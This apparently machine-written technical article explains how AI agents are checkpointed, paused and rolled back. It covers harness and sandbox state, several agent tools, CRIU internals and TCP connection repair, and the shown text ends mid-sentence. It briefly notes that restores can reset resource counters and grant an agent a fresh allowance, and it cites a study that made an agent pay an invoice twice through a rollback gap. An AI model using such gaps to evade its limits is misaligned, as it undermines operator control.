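# Checkpointing running processes to pause, inspect or roll back AI agents

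## What has to be saved when an AI agent is stopped

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running program from which the program can later continue. Operators of long computations have made checkpoints for decades. For example, a batch job processing a hundred thousand records would save its position every few dozen or few hundred records, so that a crash would erase only a few minutes' work. Checkpoints now account for a large share of the storage traffic in big computing clusters.

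AI agents are a newer kind of program and are harder to checkpoint. An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, the harness, that runs the model in a loop. The harness sends text to the model, receives its replies and runs the tools specified in them. A task can take hours, and many things can interrupt it. The machine may crash, a cloud provider may reclaim a cheap server at short notice, or an operator may want to undo the agent's last twenty minutes of work. The agent's parts sit on several machines with different owners, and only the parts that someone saved can be restored afterwards.

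### One task, turn by turn

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, use "turn" to mean one model reply, the tool actions it calls for, and their results. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

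Suppose a user asks an agent to repair an online shop whose discount codes take too much off the price. In turn one the agent reads the file `discount.py`, and in turn two it edits the file. In turn three it starts a test server, a private copy of the shop that runs in the background and loads the corrected `discount.py` into memory. In turn four it calls a remote payment company's service, which creates a discount code for the test and returns its number. In turn five the agent places a trial order on the test server, the total is right, and the line "tests passed" goes into the conversation. Someone then stops the agent.

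### Four places where the state lives

Little of what has to be saved is on the model server. The model's weights do not change during the task, and each Codex request contains the entire conversation, so the server does not need to keep the previous one. It does keep a prompt cache, which is computation left over from the part of the prompt it has already processed. Losing the cache makes the next request slower and more expensive, but no content is lost. OpenAI's interface also lets a harness refer to a stored earlier response instead of sending everything again. Codex does not use this option, but a harness that did would have part of its conversation on OpenAI's machines. Some items in a Codex conversation, including the model's reasoning, are encrypted for OpenAI's server to decrypt, so a saved copy is of limited use with another provider. Even with a perfect copy of the conversation,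 the model can reply differently the second time because it samples its replies.

The harness holds the conversation, any tool call waiting to run, the user's approvals and the count of tokens spent. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* guide makes the same division, with the agent loop, model calls and run state in the harness and the files and commands in the sandbox.

The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run, has the most varied state. The test server is a process, meaning a running program with its own memory and its own number in the operating system's list. The operating system divides that memory into pages, blocks of usually 4,096 bytes, and can track each page separately. When the process opens a file or a network connection, it receives a file descriptor, a small number such as 4. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records what that number refers to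 and how far the process has read or written. These records are outside the process's own memory, so restoring only the memory leaves the program with file descriptors that refer to nothing.

The two main kinds of sandbox are containers and virtual machines. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel with everything else on the machine, but the kernel shows them a private file system, process list and network. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own kernel. Its memory contains that kernel's records, so copying the memory saves the records too. To checkpoint a container, a tool has to extract the records from the host's kernel one kind at a time.

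The outside world also holds state, which in the example is the payment company's database with the new discount code in it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category remote services, mailboxes, payment systems and the lasting effects of the agent's earlier actions. Restoring an agent does not generally restore any of them.

### Kill, pause, checkpoint, restore, roll back

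Killing the agent ends its processes and releases their memory. Its files survive if the disk does. Pausing keeps the processes in memory but gives them no processor time. They can resume a moment later, but a power cut while they are paused destroys them. Checkpointing writes the program's state to storage. The program normally stops for at least part of that work (its frozen time) and can then continue. Restoring builds a running program from the saved copy. This can be done on another machine, and more than once. A rollback restores an earlier checkpoint and discards what the program did after it.

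Products do not always use these terms in the same way. At E2B, a company that provides cloud sandboxes for agents, "pausing" a sandbox means checkpointing its files and memory and then stopping it, so that it can resume at any later date. A "snapshot" is a checkpoint after which the original sandbox keeps running. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* page also recommends snapshots for rollback, with one taken before a risky operation and a new sandbox started from it if the operation fails. The original sandbox keeps running after the failure until someone kills it.

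### Harness inside the sandbox, or outside it

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes agents that run inside their sandbox from agents that run elsewhere and use the sandbox as a tool. If the harness runs inside, a checkpoint of the sandbox's memory and files captures the conversation along with the test server, as well as any passwords or access tokens the harness has in memory. If the harness runs outside, the same checkpoint captures `discount.py` and the test server but not the conversation, which has to be saved separately at a matching moment.

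Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran the harness, sandbox and session log (the running record of everything that happened) in a single container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Its engineers then moved the harness out of the container and stored the log outside both the harness and the sandbox. After a harness crash, a new harness can now fetch the log and resume from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can have a new container built from a standard recipe. This design protects the conversation well but does less for a running process such as a test server, because the new container doesn't restore the old one's state.

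### What existing systems save

A checkpoint's recovery boundary separates the state it restores from the state it leaves unchanged. Wu and colleagues examined twelve checkpoint systems for agents and found this boundary in three places: around the framework's own state, the workspace files, or the whole operating system or virtual machine.

LangGraph, a framework in which a developer writes an agent as a graph of steps, belongs to the first group. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers* page, LangGraph runs all the steps due in one round before starting the next, and writes a checkpoint after each round. The checkpoint contains the accumulated values (typically the messages so far) and the names of the steps that come next, but not files or processes. A graph of two steps in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. When a developer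 replays a run from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph skips the steps before it and reruns the later ones, including their model calls and requests to outside services. A developer can instead have LangGraph write only when the run exits, which is faster but leaves nothing to recover from if the process crashes midway.

The coding assistants Cline and Claude Code save files and the conversation, but not running processes. According to its *Checkpoints* page, Cline keeps a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own (Git is the standard program for keeping versions of code). After every tool use, Cline commits the project's files to it, including files that the user's own repository ignores. The user can later restore the files, the conversation, or both. Claude Code offers the same choice but tracks fewer changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, it makes a checkpoint at each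 user prompt and tracks only changes made by its file-editing tools. If the agent in the example had corrected `discount.py` with a shell command, rewinding would not undo the correction.

E2B saves the whole virtual machine, so running processes and loaded data come back with the files. It does not preserve network connections to the outside, so clients of a server inside the sandbox have to reconnect. E2B also offers *Filesystem-only snapshots*, which save the disk but not the memory, so the sandbox reboots when it resumes.

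Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, combines the first two boundaries. Some evaluations run for days, and UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* page explains how to resume one that is interrupted. The agent's code registers the variables to save, such as the message history. At a chosen interval, by default every 500,000 tokens, Inspect waits for the current turn to end and then saves those variables, its own record of events, and selected directories from the sandbox. It writes a small record file last and treats any checkpoint without that file as invalid, so a crash during saving cannot leave a partial checkpoint that looks complete. To resume, Inspect starts a fresh container, runs the setup script and copies the directories back. It also restores the totals of tokens and time used, so usage before the crash still counts toward the agent's limits.

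Background servers, open connections and everything else in the sandbox's memory are gone after a restore, and UK AISI leaves the agent to deal with the loss. Inspect also restricts what it copies back, because it writes to the new container with full administrator rights. It blocks the restore if a captured directory contains a program marked to run with its owner's privileges, so an agent that creates such a program there, for any reason, makes its own run impossible to resume.

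For the online shop, the systems differ as follows.

| | LangGraph | Cline | Claude Code | E2B, full snapshot | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | if the user chooses | if the user chooses | only with the harness inside | yes, if registered |
| Corrected `discount.py` | no | yes | yes, if the editing tool made the change | yes | yes, in a captured directory |
| Running test server | no | no | no | yes | no |
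| Code at the payment company | no | no | no | no | no |

How much it matters to save running processes depends on the agent's work. An agent that only edits text can recover without them. Wu and colleagues report in the Crab paper that, on tasks heavy with shell commands, agents recovered correctly in 28 to 42 per cent of cases when both the conversation and files were restored, and in 8 to 13 per cent when only the conversation was.

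### Why memory and files must come back together

When more places are saved, the copies can disagree, even if each is accurate, because they may come from different times. For example, a restore could take the sandbox's memory from after turn five and its files from before turn two. The test server would still compute correct totals, because it loaded the corrected code in turn three, but the file on disk would have the old bug. The agent would repeat its trial order, get the right total, and deliver the broken file.

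Smaller mismatches can also do damage. Suppose the server has written 8,000 bytes to a log, and the restored log is 5,000 bytes long. If the kernel still records position 8,000 for that file descriptor, the server can write its next line there, leaving a gap of 3,000 zero bytes. Such a gap is a nuisance in a log but could corrupt a database file.

A consistent checkpoint is one whose parts all belong to the same moment of one possible execution. Wu and colleagues make this exact in *Safe to Resume?*. For each part of a checkpoint $C$, take the events that its saved state reflects, and let $H(C)$ be all of these events together. Write $e_a \prec e_b$ when event $e_a$ contributed causally to $e_b$. The checkpoint is consistent if

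$$e_b \in H(C) \ \text{ and } \ e_a \prec e_b \quad \Longrightarrow \quad e_a \in H(C)$$

for every $e_a$ that took place in one of the captured parts. In plainer terms, a checkpoint that contains an effect must also contain its causes. The mixed restore fails because the server's memory reflects loading the corrected file and the disk does not reflect the correction.

The copies can be taken at different times and still meet the condition, but it matters which is older. Suppose an older test server had been running since before the edit. A copy of its memory from before the edit, saved with the corrected file, would meet the condition, because the task could well have been in that state after the agent changed the file and before it restarted the server.

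The conversation is also part of the state that has to be saved. If the conversation is restored from after turn five but the files are restored from before turn two, the conversation contains "tests passed" about code that is no longer there. Cline's option to restore only the files creates this mismatch by design. A user at the keyboard often wants this, because their next message can explain that the files were rolled back, but in an unattended loop nobody provides that explanation.

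Virtual machine snapshots keep the sandbox's state consistent by stopping everything in it at once. For a harness outside the sandbox, the natural time to save is the end of a turn, when no tool call is half done, but files in the sandbox may still be changing then. The steps UK AISI lists for an Inspect checkpoint do not include freezing the sandbox, so a server left running in the background could still be writing to a file while Inspect copies it.

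Restoring all this state does not undo anything outside the recovery boundary. If the shop task is rolled back to the end of turn three, harness included, the agent's memory, files and conversation agree with one another. But the payment company still has the discount code from turn four, and because the agent's side has no record of its number, the agent will probably ask for another. An extra discount code does little harm, but Wu and colleagues used the same gap to make an agent pay an invoice twice on a single approval.

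## CRIU: saving and restoring a running Linux process

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is the usual tool for checkpointing a container, such as one that holds the shop agent's test server. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use it, according to CRIU's *Main Page*. Pavel Emelyanov (2011), who led the kernel team of the container project OpenVZ, proposed it in *Checkpoint/restore mostly in the userspace*. Earlier projects had tried to build checkpointing into the kernel itself. Corbet (2013), in *Checkpoint/restart in user space*, describes the result as a large and invasive set of changes that never won much acceptance. CRIU is mostly an ordinary program that uses kernel interfaces, some of which CRIU's developers had to add.

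### Freezing the process tree

The operator gives CRIU a process ID, and CRIU saves that process and all its descendants (the process tree). For the shop, this might be a shell, the test server and the server's worker processes. They all have to stop first, because a running process could open a file or start a child that the dump would miss.

Linux has a stop signal for suspending programs, but programs can detect it and react. The Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer* page gives an example in which stopping and then continuing a shell that was started inside another shell causes both to exit. CRIU has to stop programs without their detecting it, so it uses ptrace, the interface debuggers use to control other programs. It halts each process by attaching to it, then looks for that process's threads and children.

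New processes can appear during this search, so CRIU has to repeat it. In his patch *dump: use freezer cgroup to seize processes*, which Covington (2015) reviewed, Andrey Vagin notes that CRIU fails if processes appear faster than it can collect them. An agent running a large test suite could plausibly cause this. The patch let CRIU use the kernel's freezer for control groups, which are sets of processes that the kernel manages together. A container normally has its own control group. The kernel halts the whole group, CRIU attaches to every process with ptrace, and CRIU then releases the freezer while ptrace keeps the processes stopped. By default CRIU gives up if collecting the processes takes more than ten seconds.

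### The dump

CRIU now reads most of what it needs from `/proc`, a directory of files that the kernel generates to describe running processes. CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* page lists the main items: each process's memory layout, file descriptors, and pipes. CRIU also uses ptrace to read the processor registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction.

CRIU can most easily get the contents of a process's memory and its credentials (the user it runs as and its privileges) from inside the process, so it injects a small piece of code, which its developers call the parasite. CRIU first writes a few bytes of code at the point where the process stopped, enough to make one request to the kernel for more memory. It makes the process run this code, then copies the parasite into the new memory and starts it. The parasite opens a socket, waits for commands from CRIU and carries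 them out as if the process itself had made the requests.

CRIU first works out which memory pages to save. It skips pages with no physical memory behind them and pages that still match a file on disk, such as most of a program's code, as CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* explains. CRIU's parasite code then passes the remaining pages into pipes, and CRIU writes them from the pipes into image files.

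CRIU then has to remove the parasite and leave the process as it was. The method, described in CRIU's *Parasite code*, relies on sigreturn, a system call that loads a complete set of registers from memory. Programs normally use it to resume what they were doing after handling a signal. CRIU puts the original register values in that memory beforehand, so when the parasite calls sigreturn, the process returns to the instruction where it stopped. CRIU halts it there and frees the parasite's memory.

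### Kill, leave stopped or leave running

By default, CRIU kills the processes once it has saved them. The `--leave-stopped` option instead keeps them halted in memory, and `--leave-running` lets them continue. CRIU's manual calls `--leave-running` "pretty dangerous" and advises against it unless the operator really needs it.

Letting processes continue after a dump is dangerous because the image files record which files a process had open and how far it had read or written, but generally not what was in the files. If the test server continues, it can delete a temporary file, add to its log or send more data over a connection. The saved memory then refers to files and connections that have changed, and the restore may fail. The manual's remedy is to copy the file system as well, using a script that CRIU runs after the dump is complete and before the processes continue. Regular checkpoints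 of a working agent require some version of this, since killing the agent's processes every few minutes would keep interrupting its work.

When CRIU restores a process, it checks that each open file is the same version as at the dump. It compares file sizes and, for program files, an identifier that the compiler tools put into the file. This check would catch the shortened log from the earlier example, but CRIU would miss the old version of `discount.py` and report success, because the server read that file at startup and closed it.

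### The restore

CRIU begins a restore by reading the image files to find out which processes shared a memory area or an open file. It assigns one process to create each shared resource, and the others inherit it or receive it later.

Next, CRIU recreates the process tree by forking, in which a process copies itself. Each restored process must have the process number it had when it was saved, because programs store these numbers. For example, the shell in the sandbox needs the test server's number to stop the server later. CRIU's *Changelogs* record that since release 3.14, in 2020, CRIU has used a kernel call that creates a process with a chosen number. If another process already has that number, the restore fails, which is one reason to restore into a fresh container with its own process list.

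CRIU also loads a parent process's saved pages before it forks the child, so that the two share memory as they would after a normal fork. This sharing is copy-on-write, meaning the kernel duplicates a page only when one of the processes changes it. If CRIU loaded each process's pages separately after forking, a server with eight workers could use several times as much memory after the restore as before.

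Each new process then reopens its files, creates its sockets and returns to its old working directory. It is still a copy of CRIU that holds another program's data. To finish, it has to discard CRIU's own memory and move the saved program's memory to its original addresses. Ordinary CRIU code cannot do this, because it would delete itself halfway through and crash. CRIU's *Restorer context* describes the solution, a small self-contained block of code called the restorer. CRIU looks for a range of addresses that neither CRIU nor the saved program uses, puts the restorer there and jumps to it.

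The restorer moves the memory into place and then restores the timers, credentials and threads, which CRIU leaves until this stage. Restored processes may wait for one another, and a timer started earlier would run down in the meantime. CRIU needs administrator rights for earlier steps, such as choosing process numbers, so it restores the program's credentials after them. It leaves threads until late because rearranging a process's memory is simpler while the process has only one. Finally, the restorer calls sigreturn with the saved registers, and the program continues from its next instruction.

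### How long the processes stand still

CRIU records the frozen time of each dump among the measurements that CRIU's *Statistics* page lists, and CRIU (2025) specifies that it includes both fetching the memory pages and writing them to image files. The rest of the frozen time goes to the work on `/proc`, the parasite and the kernel's records. If $M$ is the amount of memory to save, $w$ the speed at which CRIU can fetch and write it, and $t_0$ the time for everything else, then roughly

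$$T_{\text{frozen}} \approx t_0 + \frac{M}{w}$$

The second term dominates for a program with several gigabytes of memory and an ordinary disk, but $t_0$ can be larger for a small program. A sample in Coveralls' *xemul / criu / 573* (2016), a build record for CRIU, shows 135 milliseconds of frozen time, 115 of them spent dumping memory. By contrast, CRIU's *Performance research* found that in a small container with 11 processes, draining the memory took about 0.02 seconds, while reading the memory layouts from `/proc` took up to 0.2 seconds and involved more than 1,600 file openings. So $t_0$ doesn't depend on the amount of memory, but it grows with the number of processes and memory areas.

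Those measurements are undated but probably old, since they are accompanied by a complaint about an inefficiency in the restore that CRIU's developers removed in release 3.2, in June 2017. They also cover a migration to another machine, during which the processes stay frozen until the copy there is running. The freeze lasted about 3 seconds, of which the restore took 1.9.

### Pre-dump: copying most of the memory in advance

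If $M/w$ is too long, CRIU can copy most of the memory while the program runs, then freeze it only to copy the pages that have changed since. This operation is called a pre-dump.

To find the changed pages, CRIU has the kernel make all of the program's pages read-only. When the program writes to one, the processor raises a page fault, an interruption that hands control to the kernel. The kernel marks the page as "soft-dirty", makes it writable again and lets the program continue. CRIU later reads the marks and copies only those pages. This adds one fault on the first write to each page. Emelyanov (2013) notes in *Soft-Dirty PTEs* that the kernel also marks every newly allocated memory area as dirty, since CRIU could otherwise mistake a new area at an old address for an unchanged one.

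Suppose a program uses 4 GB of memory, CRIU writes 1 GB per second, and the program changes 0.2 GB per second, always in different pages.

| Step | Memory to copy | Time needed | Memory changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-dump | 4 GB | 4 s | 0.8 GB |
| Second pre-dump | 0.8 GB | 0.8 s | 0.16 GB |
| Final dump, processes frozen | 0.16 GB | 0.16 s | none |

Each round leaves a fraction $d/w$ of the one before, where $d$ is the rate at which the program changes memory. After $n$ rounds the amount left is

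$$M_n = M \left(\frac{d}{w}\right)^n$$

Two rounds therefore cut the copying during the freeze from about 4 seconds to 0.16, although total copying rises to 4.96 seconds. A third round would shorten the freeze by only another 0.13 seconds. By then $t_0$ is probably the larger part of the freeze, and pre-dumps don't reduce it.

A series of pre-dumps contains only memory, without the files, sockets and other records that a checkpoint needs. CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* warns that it "cannot and should not be used for restore" without the final dump. If the machine crashes between the second pre-dump and the final dump, the process can't be restored from the pre-dumps.

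The table also leaves out the short freezes that the pre-dumps need. In CRIU's original method, the parasite moves all the pages into pipes while the process is halted, and CRIU writes them to disk after letting the process resume. The pages have to stay in physical memory until they are written, which can leave the rest of the machine short of memory. *Optimizing the Pre-dump Algorithm* describes a version Dubey worked on in 2019, in which CRIU halts the process only to collect its memory layout, then copies the pages from outside while the process runs. The process may rearrange its memory during the copying, so CRIU has to handle failed reads. Over five pre-dumps of a 1 GB test program, total frozen time fell by 18 per cent, while the pre-dumps took about 7 per cent longer. CRIU has offered this version as an option since release 3.14, but the original method is still the default.

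Pre-dumping works badly when a program changes memory almost as fast as CRIU writes it. If $d$ is at least $w$, the rounds never get smaller. The web page *Process Migration* reports a case where migration stopped the process for 40 seconds with pre-copying and 27 seconds without it.

### What these numbers mean for an agent

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code in containers on 144 software repair tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, and sampled memory use once a second. The agent program itself used a steady amount, about 185 MB. Memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB during test runs, package installations and other commands, then fell back. In the most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, it peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

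At the illustrative 1 GB per second, copying 185 MB takes about 0.2 seconds and copying 4,060 MB takes about 4. The frozen time can therefore vary by a factor of about twenty depending on when the dump happens. With Haiku, 98.5 per cent of the jumps in memory above 300 MB came during tool calls, which took up only 28.5 per cent of the sampled time. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where 67.3 per cent of the jumps came during tool calls. Dumping an agent is usually fastest while the harness waits for the model's reply.

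Pre-dumping would not help much with the peaks. They last one or two seconds, and the first pre-dump of a 4 GB peak would take four seconds, by which time most of that memory would have been freed. Memory use also rose or fell by as much as 3 GB per second, well above the assumed write speed. (These rates are changes in the container's total memory use. A program that keeps rewriting the same pages wouldn't change the total, so the study doesn't give the true value of $d$.) For an agent like this, it's better to wait two seconds and make an ordinary dump. Pre-dumping suits an agent whose sandbox keeps a large database or dataset in memory for hours and changes little of it.

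The study covers one agent program and one benchmark, and its 185 MB figure includes the harness, which ran inside the container. An idle sandbox would use less memory if the harness ran elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues also write that an agent's context inside the process "cannot be checkpointed or migrated", unlike the externally stored state of a web service. This is too strong as a general claim, because CRIU saves process memory, but it is true of any agent whose processes CRIU cannot dump.

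### Lazy restore

Restoring also makes the program wait, because CRIU normally loads all the saved memory before the program can continue. With the option `--lazy-pages`, CRIU leaves most of the memory empty and starts the program at once. When the program accesses a missing page, a page fault stops it, and the kernel's userfaultfd mechanism reports the fault to a separate CRIU process. That process fetches the page from the image files, or from the machine where the dump took place, and the program continues. According to CRIU's *Userfaultfd*, the separate process copies the remaining pages in the background once there have been no faults for a while.

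The program starts sooner but runs unevenly at first, because it pauses whenever it needs a page that hasn't arrived, and pauses longer if the page has to cross a network. It also depends on the saved copy until the last page arrives, so it cannot continue if the source machine fails before then. An operator can combine the two methods by moving most of the memory with pre-dumps and the rest on demand. *Combining pre-copy and post-copy migration* suggests this for programs that change their memory too quickly for pre-dumps alone.

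Lazy restore suits agent rollback when the sandbox holds a lot of data and the next few turns touch little of it. It helps less with a small sandbox. In the old measurements of the 11-process container, loading data took only 26 per cent of the time spent restoring memory areas. Putting the areas in place took 73 per cent, and a lazy restore still has to do that. CRIU's implementation covers only private memory that doesn't come from a file, and it took some time to become reliable. Releases 3.8 and 3.9, in 2018, both fixed random memory corruption during lazy restores.

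### What CRIU refuses to dump

CRIU's developers prefer a failed dump to a failed restore. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* states that anything CRIU has dumped should also restore, so CRIU stops with an error when it finds something it might not be able to rebuild. Options can override the refusal in several of these cases, but the operator must then guarantee what CRIU could not check.

| What CRIU finds | Option | What the operator has to ensure |
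|---|---|---|
| A held file lock | `--file-locks` | No process outside the dump is using the lock |
| A one-way local socket to a process outside the dump | `--external` | The other end exists at the restore |
| A deleted file, still open, larger than 1 MB | `--ghost-limit` | There is room for it in the image files |
| A program attached to a terminal session | `--shell-job` | The restore uses the same option |
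| An established network connection | `--tcp-established` or `--tcp-close` | The network stays blocked until the restore, or the program can cope with a closed connection |
| An opened hardware device | none in general | The program closes the device first |
| An attached debugger | none | The debugger detaches first |

Connections to processes outside the dump are probably the most common obstacle for agents. If a harness outside the sandbox starts a command inside it and reads the output through a pipe, only one end of the pipe is in the process tree. If CRIU restored only that end, the program's next write could fail with an error that usually ends the program. CRIU's *External UNIX socket* explains that a dump must therefore include both ends of every connection by default. Exceptions are possible when somebody can reconnect the inner end, as with a program that only sends messages to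 a logging service. A two-way connection through a named local socket can't be an exception, because the outside process sees the connection close as soon as CRIU dumps the inner end and may give up on it. Designers can avoid the problem by having commands write their output to a file in the sandbox, which the harness then reads.

Open devices are harder to save because they may hold state that the program has loaded into them, and each kind of device needs its own method to read that state back. CRIU handles a few virtual devices, such as `/dev/null`, and has plugins for graphics processors. CRIU also can't dump a process that is being debugged, because it relies on ptrace, which allows only one controlling program per process. An agent stepping through a crash in a debugger, or an operator recording the sandbox's system calls with strace, will therefore block the dump.

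Despite the developers' rule, a successful dump doesn't guarantee a restore on every machine. The new processor might lack instructions that the program had started to use. CRIU checks for this by default, and the option `--cpu-cap=none` turns the check off, which the manual calls the "most dangerous mode". CRIU also works best with administrator rights on the host. Linux 5.9 added a narrower permission for checkpointing, but many dumps fail without full rights, so the operator usually makes the checkpoint from outside the sandbox.

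### What differs after a restore

The restored test server has the same process number, memory, open files and place in the program as before. But some details that a program can look up have changed, and CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists some of them. The kernel assigns new identifiers to sockets, mounted file systems and the container's private views of the system. If the server is restored under a different kernel version, a small library that the kernel places in every process may have different contents, though the program can still call it.

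The process's recorded start time also changes. Monitoring programs often identify a process by its number and start time, because Linux reuses numbers. Such a program would treat the test server as dead and its number as reused by another process. A harness that checks its background processes this way might start a second server, which would fail because the first already occupies the network port.

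Restoring a process can also change the kernel's counters of the resources it has used. If a harness uses these counters to limit an agent's processor time, the agent could get a new allowance after every restore. A harness built on CRIU would have to save the totals itself, as Inspect does.

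## Saving an open network connection

CRIU can rebuild a process's memory and open files because they are all on machines that the operator controls, but the other end of a network connection is somewhere else. Suppose the operator takes a checkpoint during turn four of the shop task, while a program in the sandbox is connected to the payment company. After the program is restored, the connection continues only if the payment company's machine accepts the program's packets as part of the same connection, and CRIU can't change anything on that machine.

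### What each end keeps

Most such connections use TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), which carries a stream of bytes in each direction over a network that may lose, repeat or reorder packets. Under RFC Editor's *RFC 9293*, the current TCP standard, every byte in a stream has a sequence number. For each connection, the kernel at each end keeps three positions:

- `SND.UNA`, the oldest byte it has sent that the other end (the peer) has not acknowledged
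- `SND.NXT`, the next byte it will send
- `RCV.NXT`, the next byte it expects to receive

Acknowledgments are cumulative, so an acknowledgment of 1200 means that every byte before number 1200 has arrived.

The kernel also holds some of the connection's data. Its send queue contains data that the peer has not acknowledged and may need again. Its receive queue contains data that has arrived but has not been read by the program. A checkpoint has to include the receive queue because the sender can delete its copy once it receives the acknowledgment, so the queue may hold the only one.

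When a connection opens, the two ends also agree on some options. CRIU's *TCP connection* lists four: the largest packet the peer accepts, the scale factor for the window (how much data a receiver can currently accept), whether a receiver may acknowledge separate pieces of data, and whether packets carry timestamps. The restored end must use the same values. With the wrong scale factor, for instance, it would miscalculate how much data the peer can accept.

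Because TCP doesn't encrypt data, most encrypted connections rely on a library inside the program, which uses the TLS protocol and keeps the keys and message counters in the process's memory. An ordinary CRIU dump therefore captures them, and anyone who can read the image files can read the keys. The kernel, however, holds the keys for TCP-AO, a less common option that lets each end check that packets come from the other. Safonov's *restore.c*, a test program for Linux, checks that a connection using TCP-AO can also be restored.

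The restored program must also have its old network address, because the kernels identify a connection by the address and port number at each end. If the program sent packets from a new address, the peer's kernel would find no matching connection and answer with a reset, the message that aborts a connection. The peer's packets would still go to the old address. The address is normally available if the program is restored on the same machine, but the operator has to move it if the program is restored on another.

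### TCP repair, step by step

Emelyanov wrote TCP repair mode for CRIU, and Linux added it in version 3.5. The mode lets a program with network administration rights read and write the kernel's records of a connection (Corbet, 2012, *TCP connection repair*).

1. With the processes frozen, CRIU adds a firewall rule that drops packets from the peer. If a container has its own network, CRIU instead runs a script that cuts off the whole container, usually by disabling its virtual network cable.
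2. CRIU switches the socket, the kernel's object for this end of the connection, into repair mode. Operations on the socket now change the kernel's records without sending any packets.
3. CRIU reads the sequence numbers, the agreed options, the current timestamp and the contents of both queues.
4. CRIU closes the socket. Closing normally sends the peer a message, but in repair mode the kernel silently deletes its records.
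5. At the restore, CRIU creates a new socket, puts it into repair mode, and sets its sequence numbers and address. It then calls `connect()`, which normally exchanges three messages with the peer but here only marks the connection as established. CRIU also refills the queues and restores the options.
6. CRIU removes the block and takes the socket out of repair mode. The kernel sends a window probe, a small packet that prompts the peer to reply, and traffic starts again.

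The block has to stay in place from the dump until the restore. If a packet from the peer reached the kernel while the socket didn't exist, the kernel would answer with a reset and the peer would abort the connection. With the option `--network-lock skip`, CRIU leaves the blocking to the operator.

These steps don't need the peer's cooperation, so repair mode is also useful outside checkpointing. In *Server Migration with TCP_REPAIR*, Vagin, Rapoport and Emelyanov use it to connect two sockets to each other without either contacting the other. They also suggest using it to spread load between servers.

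Some connections need extra work because they are only partly open or partly closed. If one end has signaled that it will send no more data, CRIU restores the connection as fully open, then repeats the signal or fakes its arrival. The option `--skip-in-flight` leaves out connections to a server that clients have started but not finished opening, so those clients have to try again. CRIU's *TCP repair TODO* lists TCP's rarely used "urgent" data as still unsupported.

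### How long the other end will wait

A blocked connection looks to the peer like a network that has stopped delivering packets. How long the peer keeps the connection open depends on whether it is waiting for an acknowledgment.

If it is, it sends the data again and waits longer after each attempt. The TCP standard recommends that it keep trying for at least 100 seconds. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *ip sysctl*, the shortest wait on Linux is 0.2 seconds, the longest is 120 seconds, and by default the kernel resends up to 15 times. If the first wait is 0.2 seconds and each later one is twice as long up to the maximum, the peer gives up after

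$$\underbrace{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + \dots + 102.4}_{\text{10 waits}} + \underbrace{6 \times 120}_{\text{6 waits}} = 924.6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 15 minutes. The real limit can be longer, because the first wait is longer on a slow network.

A CRIU freeze of a few seconds is well within this limit, though data can be delayed for longer than the freeze itself. With the shortest waits, the peer resends 0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 3.0 and 6.2 seconds after first sending the data. If the freeze lasts four seconds, the data might not arrive until after six seconds, unless the window probe prompts the peer to resend sooner.

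If the peer isn't waiting for an acknowledgment, TCP sets no limit on how long the connection can stay idle. The exception is keepalive, in which a kernel sends small test packets, called probes, over an idle connection to check whether the other end is still there. The TCP standard requires keepalive to be off by default, and on Linux it runs only if the program turns it on. The kernel then waits until the connection has been idle for two hours, sends nine probes 75 seconds apart, and, if none gets a reply, closes the connection about 2 hours and 11 minutes after the last traffic. If the connection had already been idle for an hour and a half before the freeze, about 41 minutes would be left.

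In practice, something other than TCP usually ends the connection first. The Linux manual page *tcp(7)* says that application timeouts and connection tracking may have much shorter limits. Connection tracking is the record that a firewall or address translator keeps of each connection it handles. If the translator between a sandbox and the internet deletes its record, the connection is useless even though both ends still have theirs. Many web clients and servers also close an idle connection after seconds or minutes. If a sandbox stays stopped overnight, it's safest to assume that every outside connection is lost.

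Connections are easier to preserve if the operator only freezes a container's processes, without taking a checkpoint. The host's kernel keeps running and acknowledges incoming data until the receive queue is full, then reports a window of zero. The peer has to keep the connection open as long as the kernel answers its probes, so TCP itself allows the pause to last indefinitely. The Linux default for the receive queue is 131,072 bytes, so a text reply of a few tens of kilobytes could arrive in full while the program that requested it is frozen.

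### Why the connection fails after a rollback

After a pause, the restored end has the same sequence numbers as before, and the peer still has every byte that was blocked, because those bytes were never acknowledged. After a rollback, neither is true.

In this example, the agent's end of the connection is about to send byte 1000 at the checkpoint and expects to receive byte 5000 next. Each end has acknowledged everything the other has sent, and packets carry no timestamps. After the checkpoint, the agent's end sends 200 bytes, numbered 1000 to 1199. The peer accepts and acknowledges them, so it now expects byte 1200. The peer sends 300 bytes, numbered 5000 to 5299, and the agent's end acknowledges them. The peer then deletes its copy and will next send byte 5300.

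| | Agent's end at the checkpoint | Agent's end before the rollback | Agent's end after the rollback | Peer after the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next byte to send | 1000 | 1200 | 1000 | 5300 |
| Next byte expected | 5000 | 5300 | 5000 | 1200 |

The operator now rolls back, and the agent writes a new request, which may differ from the old one. The kernel numbers the new request from 1000 again. The TCP standard has the peer accept a packet of data only if its first or last byte falls within the receive window, which is $W$ bytes long and starts at the next byte the peer expects:

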